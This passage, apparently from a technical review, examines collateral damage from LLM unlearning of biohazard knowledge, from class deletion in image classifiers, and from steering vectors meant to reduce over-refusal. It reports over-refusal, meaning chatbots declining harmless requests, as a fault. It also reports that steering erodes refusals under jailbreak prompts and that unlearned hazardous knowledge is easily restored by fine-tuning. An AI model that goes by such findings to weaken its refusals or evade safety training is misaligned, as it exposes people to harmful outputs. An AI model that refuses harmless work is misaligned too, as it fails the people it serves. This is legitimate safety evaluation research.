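More importantly, neither figure measures how often the model fails on ordinary questions. The 98.7% is 74 out of 75 questions, which Ko and colleagues selected because the unlearned model had answered them terribly. A figure near 100% was therefore almost guaranteed, and it mainly confirms that the failures recur when the model answers again. The near set is better evidence because nobody chose its questions by looking at the unlearned model's answers. But its questions are machine-written and are about keywords from the forget set, and with only 105 of them, the margin of error for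 RMU is about ten percentage points either way.

The search does establish that holes exist and roughly where they are. For RMU, the searched questions mostly concerned virology, vaccines and related treatments, even though the search had also started from 800 questions about general Wikipedia text. This suggests that RMU's damage was concentrated near its target. When asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, the model replied with an incoherent string of words. For the three other methods, the searched questions ranged over cooking, history and folklore. After NPOGD, for example, the model could not explain how to catch a butterfly. The starting questions may account for some of this spread, because they included a test of common myths and misconceptions.

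The damage can also come late in training, with the last few percentage points of forgetting. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. After 600 steps, graders judged 4% of the model's replies to the target prompts harmful, and it failed only 0.6% of the near questions. By step 740, graders judged none of its replies harmful, but it failed 38.5% of the near questions. Stopping at step 600 would have left some harmful replies but a far more intact model, although the search could find holes even then.

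### What happened when the holes were repaired

Ko and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on the LLMU model, neither of them on biology. In the first, they trained the finished model further on the holes they had found, either directly on good answers or by penalising KL divergence from reference predictions. They then ran a new search. In the second, they added the holes to the retained data, repeated the unlearning from the start and searched again, for three rounds.

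| LLMU model | Harmful replies | Near set scoring 1 | New searched set scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Further training on answers | 10% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Further training with KL | 90% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Repeated unlearning, round 1 | 0% | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Repeated unlearning, round 2 | 0% | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Repeated unlearning, round 3 | 0% | 27.6% | 91.7% |

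Further training closed the known holes but brought back harmful replies. With KL, new holes were hard to find, but by then the unlearning had mostly been undone. Repeated unlearning kept harmful replies at zero. In rounds 1 and 3, the model failed fewer near-set questions than before the repair, but in round 2 it failed far more. The high figures in the last column should be discounted as before, because each search again selected for failure.

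In round 2, the model failed 65.2% of the near set, or about 105 of the 161 questions. The retained data in every round included 100 of those 161, so the model must have failed dozens of questions it had just been trained on. Including a question in the retained data evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can still answer it, but it does make the question unsuitable as a control. For example, TruthfulQA, the test of common myths, was in the retained data for the three methods aimed at harmful samples, and scores on it rose after unlearning while scores on other tests mostly fell.

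### Harmless questions beside forget-related text

All the tests so far change what the question is about. Ling and colleagues left the questions alone and changed the text around them, much as CounterFact+ did by putting an edit sentence in front of questions about neighbouring facts. They used three versions, and graded only the harmless answer each time:

- **MMLU Perturbed** replaces one wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forgotten subject. For example, the name of a virus becomes an option in a question about scar tissue.
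- **WMDP→MMLU** puts a WMDP question and its answer before an unrelated MMLU question, such as one on abstract algebra.
- **Bio-MNCP** adds a short label, either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk", to a question on something like accounting.

The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B, in per cent. RA², the method that Ling and colleagues propose, appears in the last row.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU | Bio-MNCP, "biosecurity risk" |
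|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU lowered the model's accuracy by 1.6 points on plain MMLU and by 26.4 points when a WMDP question came first, which left it close to guessing. The added text can't explain this by itself, because the original model scored 55.9% on the same prompts. The original model did better on MMLU Perturbed than on plain MMLU, probably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about scars. Comparing the RMU model's score on MMLU Perturbed with its own plain MMLU score would therefore underestimate the damage.

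Ling and colleagues give an example in which the model writes its own answer. After RMU, Zephyr could still name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. But when the question came with a preface describing it as part of a biosecurity risk review, Zephyr replied "This is a saaaa". The preface contained no hazardous information and stated that the user needed no operational instructions.

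The mechanism is probably like that of the loud facts. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it processes text like the forget corpus, and attention heads can carry those activations forward to the harmless question. The model has therefore learned a new response to the subject instead of simply forgetting it, and that response also affects how it processes the rest of the prompt.

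To prevent this, RA² keeps 5,000 activations from ordinary text as anchors during training and pulls each activation from the forget corpus towards the few nearest anchors instead of towards a random vector. To test whether direction matters, Ling and colleagues reversed the pull so that it pushed activations away from the anchors with the same strength. Pulling and pushing gave similar accuracy on the two standard tests, WMDP averaged over biology and computer security (30.6% and 29.3%) and MMLU (56.8% and 57.2%). On WMDP→MMLU, however, pulling scored 44.6% and pushing 25.9%.

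The strength of the pull also matters. When Ling and colleagues pulled a third harder, average WMDP accuracy fell to 28.1% and WMDP→MMLU accuracy fell to 32.6%. RMU scored 29.5% on WMDP→MMLU with an average WMDP accuracy of 27.6%, so much of RA²'s lead on Zephyr may come from unlearning slightly less. The case for RA² is better on Qwen3-8B, where it unlearned somewhat more than RMU on average and still scored 50.6% on WMDP→MMLU, against RMU's 44.5%. The original Qwen model scored 73.0%, though, so both methods still substantially reduced accuracy on harmless questions.

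Bio-MNCP has the cleanest design because both versions of a prompt contain a label, so the presence of extra text can't cause a difference between them. Ling and colleagues measured how much further the unlearned model's answer scores moved from the original model's under the label "biosecurity risk" than under "general biology". The extra movement was 1.44 for RMU, 0.60 for RA² and 0.07 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent had the smallest difference because it had ruined the model under both labels, leaving its accuracy at 20.8%. A small difference is therefore reassuring only if the model still performs well under both labels.

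### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities a model gives to four answer letters, so it can miss severe damage to the model's ability to write. After Ling and colleagues applied GradDiff to Zephyr, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 50.8%, a loss some readers might accept in exchange for unlearning. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the score fell from 34.8 to 0.0. The model still had 47.3% multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU Perturbed, but when it had to write out answers to 500 questions from that test, every output was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive.

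Ataee and Triantafillou's results show an even wider gap. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model finds a text harder to predict, on text close to the target (general bioscience and programming) and on ordinary Wikipedia text. They also measured how unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to each of its weights, calculated as the square of how steeply the loss on a text changes when that weight moves a little. They class the result as globally destructive if this sensitivity profile changes about as much on Wikipedia text as on text about the target, specifically if the change on Wikipedia is more than 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the changes on target and near text.

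They applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the results were globally destructive and appear below, with RMU and NPO for comparison. NPO treats target text as examples of what not to say.

| Method | Accuracy lost, WMDP | Accuracy lost, near MMLU subjects | Perplexity multiplied by, near text | Perplexity multiplied by, Wikipedia | Change in sensitivity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
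| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 10² | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | 10³⁰ | 1.1 | 1.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ | 15.3% |
| Gradient difference | 55.1% | 59.0% | 10⁷⁰ | 10² | 11.4% |
| SPUL | 55.1% | 59.0% | 10³³ | 10²⁹ | 21.9% |
| LoKU+FILA | 58.9% | 59.0% | 10⁴ | 10³ | 12.2% |

The globally destructive models have the lowest WMDP scores of the 12, so they would rank first on forgetting alone. Testing on MMLU would have revealed the damage, since their general accuracy also collapsed. NPO is a more worrying case for the usual pair of tests. It lost only 16.4% of its accuracy on the near subjects, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, but its perplexity on near text rose by a factor of about 10³⁰. Such a model assigns almost no probability to ordinary sentences about biology, even when it can still choose the right answer to a multiple-choice biology question.

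Written answers can show less damage than multiple choice. With a WMDP question in front, RMU's multiple-choice accuracy on Zephyr was close to guessing, but its written answers still overlapped with the correct ones about two thirds as much as the original model's did (18.1 against 27.9 on a measure of shared wording). An open-ended control far from the target can also miss damage near it. RMU's score on open-ended TruthfulQA fell only from 34.8 to 34.5. The control has to be close to the target and use the format in which people will use the model.

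A ruined model can also look robust. Ataee and Triantafillou tried to restore the lost knowledge by training each unlearned Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget corpus. RMU's WMDP accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, about as much as unlearning had removed. The globally destructive models in this test regained between 0 and 1.2 points. Someone looking for unlearning that an attacker can't reverse might choose these models, even though there was hardly a working model left to restore.

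The sensitivity profile doesn't replace tests of behaviour. Across the 12 methods, the difference between the profile's change on target text and its change on near text barely correlated (−0.13) with the corresponding difference in accuracy. With DPO, a relative of NPO, sensitivity changed by 17.8% on near text, but accuracy on the near subjects fell by only 6.6%. Either the measure detects damage that multiple-choice questions miss, or it detects changes that don't matter. Ataee and Triantafillou say they can't tell which from their comparison.

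Their classes also describe a method applied to a particular model. RMU had almost no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B. It affected the target somewhat more than the surrounding knowledge on two Llama models, and affected the surrounding knowledge at least as much as the target on Zephyr. A control result on one model is therefore weak evidence about the same method's effects on another.

### Where the target ends

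A serious objection to much of this evidence is that some of the loss is intended. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help someone pass a genetics course or make a weapon. Rinberg and colleagues explain that a dangerous capability may consist of simpler pieces with innocent uses, and that a model that keeps all the pieces might reassemble the capability. Removing it then means removing some of the pieces, along with other harmless knowledge that depends on them. They suspect that a perfectly flat curve on RippleBench would be undesirable, because it would mean too little forgetting near the target and too much far away.

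Ataee and Triantafillou turn this into the rule that no question in a near control set may require information that someone has asked to remove. If one does, a wrong answer after unlearning is intended, and a method that damages the "control" set more than the target could be working correctly. They add that no measurement on the model can check whether a set follows this rule. Whoever builds the test has to decide what the deletion request covers.

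The other researchers define harmless knowledge differently. Ling and colleagues consider an answer harmless if it neither conveys the forbidden knowledge nor helps anyone infer or retrieve it. This would exclude a lot of ordinary microbiology if "helps" covers background knowledge. Ko and colleagues exclude any question that can be answered from the forget set, so the boundary depends on which documents that set contains. Their biology documents are full of harmless text, so the filter treats much harmless biology as part of the target. They give this as the likely reason that only 105 of the 1,000 near questions survived, compared with 161 of 200 for the other target. RMU's 45.7% failure rate covers only those 105 questions, so if RMU also ruined the model's answers to most of the rest, the study would not count that as damage.

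The dual-use reply can eliminate the near control set. Moving a harmless question into the target means that a loss on it no longer counts against the method. As more questions move, the remaining controls are further from the target, until only general tests like MMLU are left. I think it is better to put disputed questions, which might include much of general virology, in a third group and report the loss there separately, without calling it success or damage. A hospital and a biosecurity agency could then reasonably disagree about whether the same result was worth it.

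The reply also doesn't account for every loss. Removing hazardous knowledge should only impair answers to questions that depend on that knowledge. Algebra doesn't depend on it, so an RMU model's failure on algebra after a WMDP question can't be a necessary result of the removal. A developer might still want a model to stop cooperating once a conversation turns to weapons, but that is a separate goal from removing knowledge, and a plain refusal would achieve it better. That reason doesn't apply to the chlorophyll example. Gibberish is damage in any band, because a model that only lacked some biology could still write a sentence saying so.

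Finally, accepting a loss of useful biology for the sake of safety makes sense only if the model becomes safer. Fifty documents were enough to restore about as much of the WMDP score as RMU had removed from Llama-3.1-8B. The loss of benign knowledge near the target may have been intended, but it came with very little added safety if the dangerous knowledge is that easy to restore.

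## Deleting a class from an image classifier: comparison with a retrained model

Much of the argument over unlearning biology was about which losses were intended. With a small image classifier, researchers can settle this by training a second model from scratch without the deleted images and using it as the reference. If both models misclassify a picture, the error is a consequence of deleting the data. If only the unlearned model does, the unlearning method is probably to blame. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, call such unnecessary losses collateral forgetting. Retraining their main classifier took about 26 minutes on a single graphics processor.

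Their first example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the 9s from a trained classifier by gradient ascent and, separately, by random labelling, which trains the model on the 9s with randomly chosen labels. Neither method used the other digits for training. For each of the nine remaining digits, they plotted the drop in accuracy relative to the retrained model against the digit's closeness to the 9s in the network's internal representation. With both methods, the drop was larger for digits whose representations were closer to those of the 9s. Nine points are weak evidence of a trend, even when averaged over ten repeats, so a larger experiment provides better evidence.

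### Deleting half of the couches

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes of equal size. Dolgova and Stich trained a network on it and then deleted half of the training images of couches. The other half remains, so the model should still recognise couches and should not score zero on the deleted images. A model retrained without the deleted images classified 47.4% of them correctly.

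To measure closeness, they take the original model's activations in the layer before the output and average them over the deleted images. They then compute the cosine similarity between this average and every other image's activations, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no overlap. After sorting the images into bins by similarity, they calculate for each bin *B*

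Δ(*B*) = accuracy of the retrained model on *B* − accuracy of the unlearned model on *B*.

A second version compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label. Like the Neighborhood Magnitude in fact editing, it also reflects losses too small to change the answer. The two gaps were largest in the bins of images most similar to the deleted couches, for both retained training images and new test images.

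The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted data and shifts them accordingly. Plain fine-tuning continues training the model on the retained images.

| Model | Deleted couches | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
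| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 |

After influence unlearning, the model's accuracy is 25 points below the retrained model's on the retained couches but only 0.3 points below on average over all retained images. Retained couches make up about 0.5% of the retained images, so losing 25 points on them lowers the average by only about 0.13 points. Gradient ascent did not separate the couches it was meant to remove (68.6% accuracy) from those it was meant to keep (66.6%).

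The size of these losses depends partly on how Dolgova and Stich chose each method's settings. They picked the setting with the lowest accuracy on the deleted couches among those that kept accuracy above 90% on all retained images and above 70% on the retained couches. This rule allows a loss of nearly 30 points on retained couches. Gentler settings would probably have done less damage, but gradient ascent and influence unlearning had already removed less than retraining would have.

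Plain fine-tuning doesn't show the local pattern, since it lost 5.8 points on all retained images and 4.5 on retained couches. But it also removed the least, so the lack of a local pattern isn't a reason to prefer it.

Gradient ascent followed the same pattern for five other classes, including sharks and apples. It lost 28 to 43 points of accuracy on the retained half of the affected class, but 2 to 4 points on all retained images. Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were mixed. After Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the 9s by random labelling, the model had 99.6% accuracy on all retained images but only 36.3% on the retained 9s, all of which the retrained model got right. Gradient ascent could not show damage concentrated near the target here, because it changed almost nothing when they deleted half of the 9s and ruined the whole model when they deleted 90%.

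### Why the damage gathers near the deleted images

Dolgova and Stich prove their explanation for simple linear models. Such a model multiplies an image's features *x* by its weights and adds up the results. A step of gradient ascent on one deleted example *x*ᶠ changes the weights by a multiple of *x*ᶠ. The prediction for another example *x* therefore moves by that multiple times ⟨*x*, *x*ᶠ⟩, the overlap between the two. Retraining without a single example hardly changes the prediction for *x*, so nearly all of this movement is damage. The expected squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

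⟨*x*, *x*ᶠ⟩² × *cσ*²,

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here *σ*² is the noise in the data, and *c* depends on *x*ᶠ and on the number and size of the steps, but not on *x*. An example with an overlap of 0.9 suffers nine times as much excess error as one with an overlap of 0.3. In ROME's formula for editing facts, the overlap between two subjects' keys has a similar effect.

Random labelling works differently but has a similar result. In a model that chooses between two classes, coin-flip labels push the score of each deleted example towards zero, or a 50% probability for each class. The score of any other example moves too, in proportion to how much of that example can be built from the deleted examples' features. Suppose a deleted example's score falls from 4 to 0, and a retained example shares 80% of its features with the deleted one. The retained example's score then falls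 by 3.2. If it started at 3.5, the probability of the right class drops from 97% to 57%. The retrained model would still give the retained example a score of 3.5, because in this setting that model fits the retained examples exactly.

Retraining would not have produced a 50% probability for the deleted example either. A model that has never seen a class usually assigns its images to similar classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, removed cars from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and found that retrained models mostly called them trucks. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise trucks from the score a model gives to "truck", and applied it to cars. It classified 90.1% of the cars as trucks when the scores came from retrained models, 35.2% after random labelling and 17.1% after gradient ascent.

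Gradient ascent has no target, although it should stop once the loss on a deleted example reaches the retrained model's loss on that example. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem and note that the right stopping point may differ between examples. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, offer a hypothesis for why relabelling methods did so badly when deleted and retained images overlapped in representation. They suggest that when training forces a deleted image into a wrong class, the model also assigns that class to retained images with nearly the same representation.

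In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted aquarium fish from the "fish" group of a classifier that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups. A retrained model would probably still call most aquarium fish "fish", since the other four kinds of fish remain in the training data. DELETE, an existing method, instead reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to zero and accuracy on the other four kinds from 100% to 3.6%. Accuracy on images outside the group stayed at 98.4%, so the average over all retained classes would be about 94.5%, which looks like a modest loss.

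Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the deleted class and compare their results with the original model. Their method also reached zero accuracy on the aquarium fish in the training data, but it then trained on the other fish while keeping the loss on the deleted ones high. Its accuracy on the other fish was 98.2% in training and 78.2% on new pictures, where the original model scored 80.0%. Aiming for the wrong accuracy on a deleted class therefore tends to reduce accuracy on similar images, but a deep network can learn to treat those images differently if the training explicitly protects them.

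### What fine-tuning on retained data repairs

Training on the retained data as well undoes part of this damage. In Dolgova and Stich's linear setting, random labelling combined with training on all the retained data eventually matches the retrained model on every retained training example. New examples are a different matter. Write a new example as *x* = *x*ʳ + *x*ᶠ, where *x*ʳ is built from the features of retained examples and *x*ᶠ from those of deleted ones. If the retrained model's score for *x* is *s*(*x*), the unlearned model's score is

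*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*ᶠ).

The part of the score that came from *x*ᶠ is missing, and further training on the retained examples cannot restore it. The edited model can therefore match the retrained model perfectly on retained training images but differ from it on new images of the same kind.

Dolgova and Stich therefore try to improve the targets. They train a small network, the teacher, on the 1,000 retained images closest to the deleted ones, and use its predictions as targets for the deleted images. The main model then trains on the deleted images with these targets and on the retained data. They also try teachers trained on random retained images and on the most distant ones, changing only the targets.

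| Images used to train the teacher | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |
| Random | 20.0 | 97.6 | 37.6 |
| Most distant | 15.9 | 96.2 | 37.8 |
| (Retrained model) | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 |

The results fit the theory. Accuracy on the retained couches is nearly the same whichever teacher supplies the targets, because the model trains on those images. On new couches, the model's accuracy is about 12 points below the retrained model's with the poor teachers and about 7 points below with the good one. This 5-point difference is only suggestive, because it is no larger than the spread between runs.

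In practice, training stops long before the theoretical limit. The random-label method in the couch experiment evidently trained on retained images, since it took as long as plain fine-tuning, yet it still lost 11.4 points on retained couches. On new couches it scored 0.6 points above the retrained model. It may still have done damage there, because it removed less of the deleted data's influence than retraining does, which raises accuracy on new couches and can cancel out the damage.

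### A control set of nearest neighbours

Deletion requests can also concern unrelated images from every class, which, unlike couches, form no obvious neighbourhood. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, built a near control set for this case. They trained a classifier on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10 and picked 5,000 at random for deletion. For each of these, they found the retained image of the same class with the highest cosine similarity to it in the original model's representation. After removing duplicates, they had a "retain-similar" set of 4,575 images.

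They used it to compare two ways of choosing which weights to reset and retrain on the retained data. The baseline picks the weights that matter most for the deleted images. Their best alternative first subtracts each weight's importance for the retained images. The table gives the gap to the retrained model in percentage points.

| Method | Retain-similar set | All retained images | Test images |
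|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2.58 |
| Alternative | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Here the near control set shows less damage than the average, the reverse of the couch result. (The paper's discussion gives the baseline's retain-similar gap as 0.49, but that is the figure for all retained images.) Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that an image with a very close neighbour tends to be typical of its class, so the model can relearn it from features that many images share. The full retained set also contains odd images that the model had to memorise individually, which are harder to recover.

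The design of the retain-similar set probably contributes as well. Random deletion removes images from all over the dataset, so most retained images have a deleted image nearby, and the nearest neighbours differ less from the rest. Restricting the search to the same class also leaves out lookalikes from other classes, such as a cat that resembles a deleted bird. Most importantly, the model trained on every image in the set again after the reset, which brings accuracy close to the maximum. A gap of 0.31 points is about 14 images out of 4,575, and 0.04 points is about two. For the baseline, the gap on test images, which the model never trained on, is more than eight times the gap on the retain-similar set. A set of test images close to the deleted ones would be a more sensitive control.

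### Limits of the retrained reference

Retraining twice with different random seeds gives two somewhat different models, so a single retrained model is an uncertain reference. In the couch experiment, retrained models varied little on retained couches (a standard deviation of 0.3 points) but much more on new ones (5.2 points). Georgiev and colleagues therefore compare, for each image, the distribution of outputs from unlearned models with the distribution from retrained ones. They report the 95th percentile of the differences as well as the mean, so that averaging doesn't hide a minority of badly affected images.

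Unlearning results also depend on the starting model, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) shows that results from only one can be unreliable. In an extreme case from *SUPREME* (2026), the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models averaged 55 points over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 38.

Equal accuracy doesn't make two models equivalent, either. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared 170 unlearned models with both the retrained model and the original. In 132 cases, unlearning brought accuracy on the deleted and retained data closer to the retrained model's, but it did not generally bring the activations closer.

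Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, describe revisiting even a small part of the retained data as prohibitive. They also find that the effect of unlearning depends on the order of a model's training stages, a problem that a larger budget wouldn't solve. They fine-tuned several language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one dataset by the same procedure each time. The resulting change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. A method that uses only the forget set and ignores the order of training can't always match a retrained model.

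Evaluations of language models usually take the unmodified model as the reference, although some change from it may be legitimate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model unlearned with the alternative method scored 4.60 points below the original on test images but only 0.64 below the retrained model. On cats, it scored 9.4 points below the original and 1.5 above the retrained model. A reference model should differ from the original only in the data left out of its training, but the retrained model had 35 passes through its data and the original had 50, which may explain part of the contrast.

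The couch experiment gives cleaner evidence because its retrained models all followed the same training schedule. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches instead of half, the retrained model's accuracy on all test images fell only from 72.1% to 71.7%, but its accuracy on new couches fell from 49.6% to 17.8%. Like collateral damage, the legitimate effects of deletion are concentrated near the target. Comparison with an unmodified model is therefore adequate for a control set far from the target, but for a near one it can't distinguish collateral damage from losses that retraining would also have caused.

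## Steering a model to refuse less: three control populations

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so a researcher can compare the same model with and without steering. But the researcher still has to choose which inputs to test, and a poor choice can hide a serious loss of safety.

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, but many chatbots also decline harmless ones that sound dangerous, a fault called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that Llama-3-8B refused to help set up a debate website focused on free speech.

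Making a model refuse less might also make it less safe. *OR-Bench* (2024), a large set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, found a rank correlation of 0.89 between models' over-refusal and their rejection of toxic prompts. But across 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.70% and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70%. The two projects used different models and prompts, and a correlation across models is weak evidence about the effect of changing one model. Still, Qwen's figures show that both rates can be low at once, so it is at least possible that an intervention could lower over-refusal without increasing unsafe answers.

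### Plain harmful requests as a near control set

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for a way to make a model refuse less. They averaged the activations of Llama 2 7B over harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and pseudo-harmful requests, which are harmless but easily mistaken for harmful. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a true-refusal vector *v*, and subtracting it from the pseudo-harmful average gives a false-refusal vector *w*. Ablating a vector removes the part of every activation that points along it.

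| Vector ablated | Pseudo-harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| True refusal, *v* | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal, *w* | 100% | 46.1% |
| False refusal without its overlap with *v* | 65.6% | 3.1% |

Judged on pseudo-harmful requests alone, ablating *w* worked perfectly. The harmful requests, a near control set, show that it also removed nearly half of the refusals the model should have kept. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced *w* with

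*w*′ = *w* − *λ*(*v* · *w*)*v*,

where *v* has length 1 and *λ* sets how much of the overlap to remove. With all of it removed, the model answered hardly any more harmful requests than before. It also answered fewer of the harmless ones than it did after ablating *w* itself.

Steering doesn't always pass this check. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), steering somewhat reduced over-refusal in models that take spoken requests, but it could also reduce refusals of harmful requests.

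### Goyal and Daumé's three checks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether a vector that passes this check is safe to use. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as school mathematics. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour. A model steered to help with a realistic prop knife for a play should still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Robust specificity means that steering preserves the related behaviour even when the inputs change or someone tries to defeat it. The model should still refuse the bomb request when it comes with a jailbreak, text written to get around safety training.

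The paper's own term "control specificity" is easy to misread. "Control" here means the related behaviour that steering should preserve, not a control set. All three checks use control sets, because steering should leave their results unchanged. The tests of unrelated abilities are far control sets, the plain harmful requests are a near one, and the jailbreak prompts are a harder version of that near set.

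The experiment covered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of finding a direction:

- DiffMean subtracts the average activation of unwanted examples from that of wanted ones.
- LinearProbe trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights.
- SSV (supervised steering vector) learns a vector that makes the wanted answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the classifier's objective with SSV's.
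- PartialOR is Wang and colleagues' method of ablating *w*′.

For the first four methods, the wanted examples were harmless and pseudo-harmful requests with helpful answers, and the unwanted ones were pseudo-harmful requests with refusals. In the main experiment, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests with refusals to the wanted examples so that the vector would preserve those refusals. They then chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with pseudo-harmful requests and with harmful ones.

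They measured efficacy on two sets of pseudo-harmful requests: PHTest, which also supplied the training examples, and the hard subset of OR-Bench. For general specificity, they used MMLU, GSM8K and the fluency of answers to ordinary instructions. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench. For the robustness check, they prepended each of 25 existing jailbreak texts to 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts. They scored safety as one minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content.

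### Two checks passed and one failed

The table shows results before and after steering for the simplest method and for PartialOR, which was designed to protect genuine refusals. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Method | Compliance, OR-Bench | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DiffMean | 43 → 58 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
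| Llama-3.1-8B | PartialOR | 43 → 100 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DiffMean | 52 → 86 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PartialOR | 52 → 87 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DiffMean | 64 → 95 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PartialOR | 64 → 92 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DiffMean | 35 → 54 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |
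| Gemma-2-2B | PartialOR | 35 → 55 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score started at 55 and fell by 19 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a loss of 35 to 55%, which is relative to the starting score.

The other two checks mostly passed. They found a significant loss of general ability only with SSV on Qwen, and a significant loss of safety on plain harmful requests in four of the 20 combinations, the largest being 10 points. These passes are weaker evidence than they look, however. With 500 questions per test, even the seven-point fall in Llama's MMLU accuracy did not count as significant. Gemma could hardly have failed the general check at all, because it scored 0 on GSM8K before steering and 29 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. (The zero came mostly from ignored formatting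 instructions, and more lenient grading showed no clear change after steering either.)

Goyal and Daumé also used plain harmful requests to build most of the vectors and set the steering strength, so good results on similar requests are partly a product of the design. Some requests may even appear in both training and testing, because they used JailbreakBench for both and it contains only 100 harmful requests. The added refusals gave little protection against jailbreaks. When they left these examples out, DiffMean lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by the same 28 points.

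SSV on Qwen had the smallest loss under jailbreaks, five points, but it was not a precise intervention, since it also cut MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 and did not increase compliance on OR-Bench. Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods that reduced over-refusal the most often lost the most robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the PHTest results fit this pattern, but the OR-Bench results don't. PartialOR gained 57 points on OR-Bench and lost 25 under jailbreaks, while DiffMean gained only 15 and lost 28. Answering more harmless requests therefore does not always mean a larger loss of robustness.

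### Why plain requests missed the damage

A model may refuse plain harmful requests by a wide margin and jailbreak prompts by a narrow one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it refuses whenever an internal signal is above 0. The signal is 6 for a plain bomb request, 2 for the same request with a jailbreak, and 1 for the question about killing a Python process. Steering that lowers every signal by 3 makes the model answer the Python question, as intended, but also the jailbreak prompt. The model still refuses the plain request, though its signal has dropped from 6 to 3.

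Goyal and Daumé's activation plots are consistent with this account. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, so a push towards compliance could easily carry them across the boundary. But the plots show only two dimensions of the activations at one layer, and nobody moved the activations to test the explanation. A test could measure how likely the model is to begin with a refusal, instead of counting final answers. Wang and colleagues calculate a score of this kind to select their vectors. If steering reduces the margin on plain requests, the score should fall even where the model still refuses.

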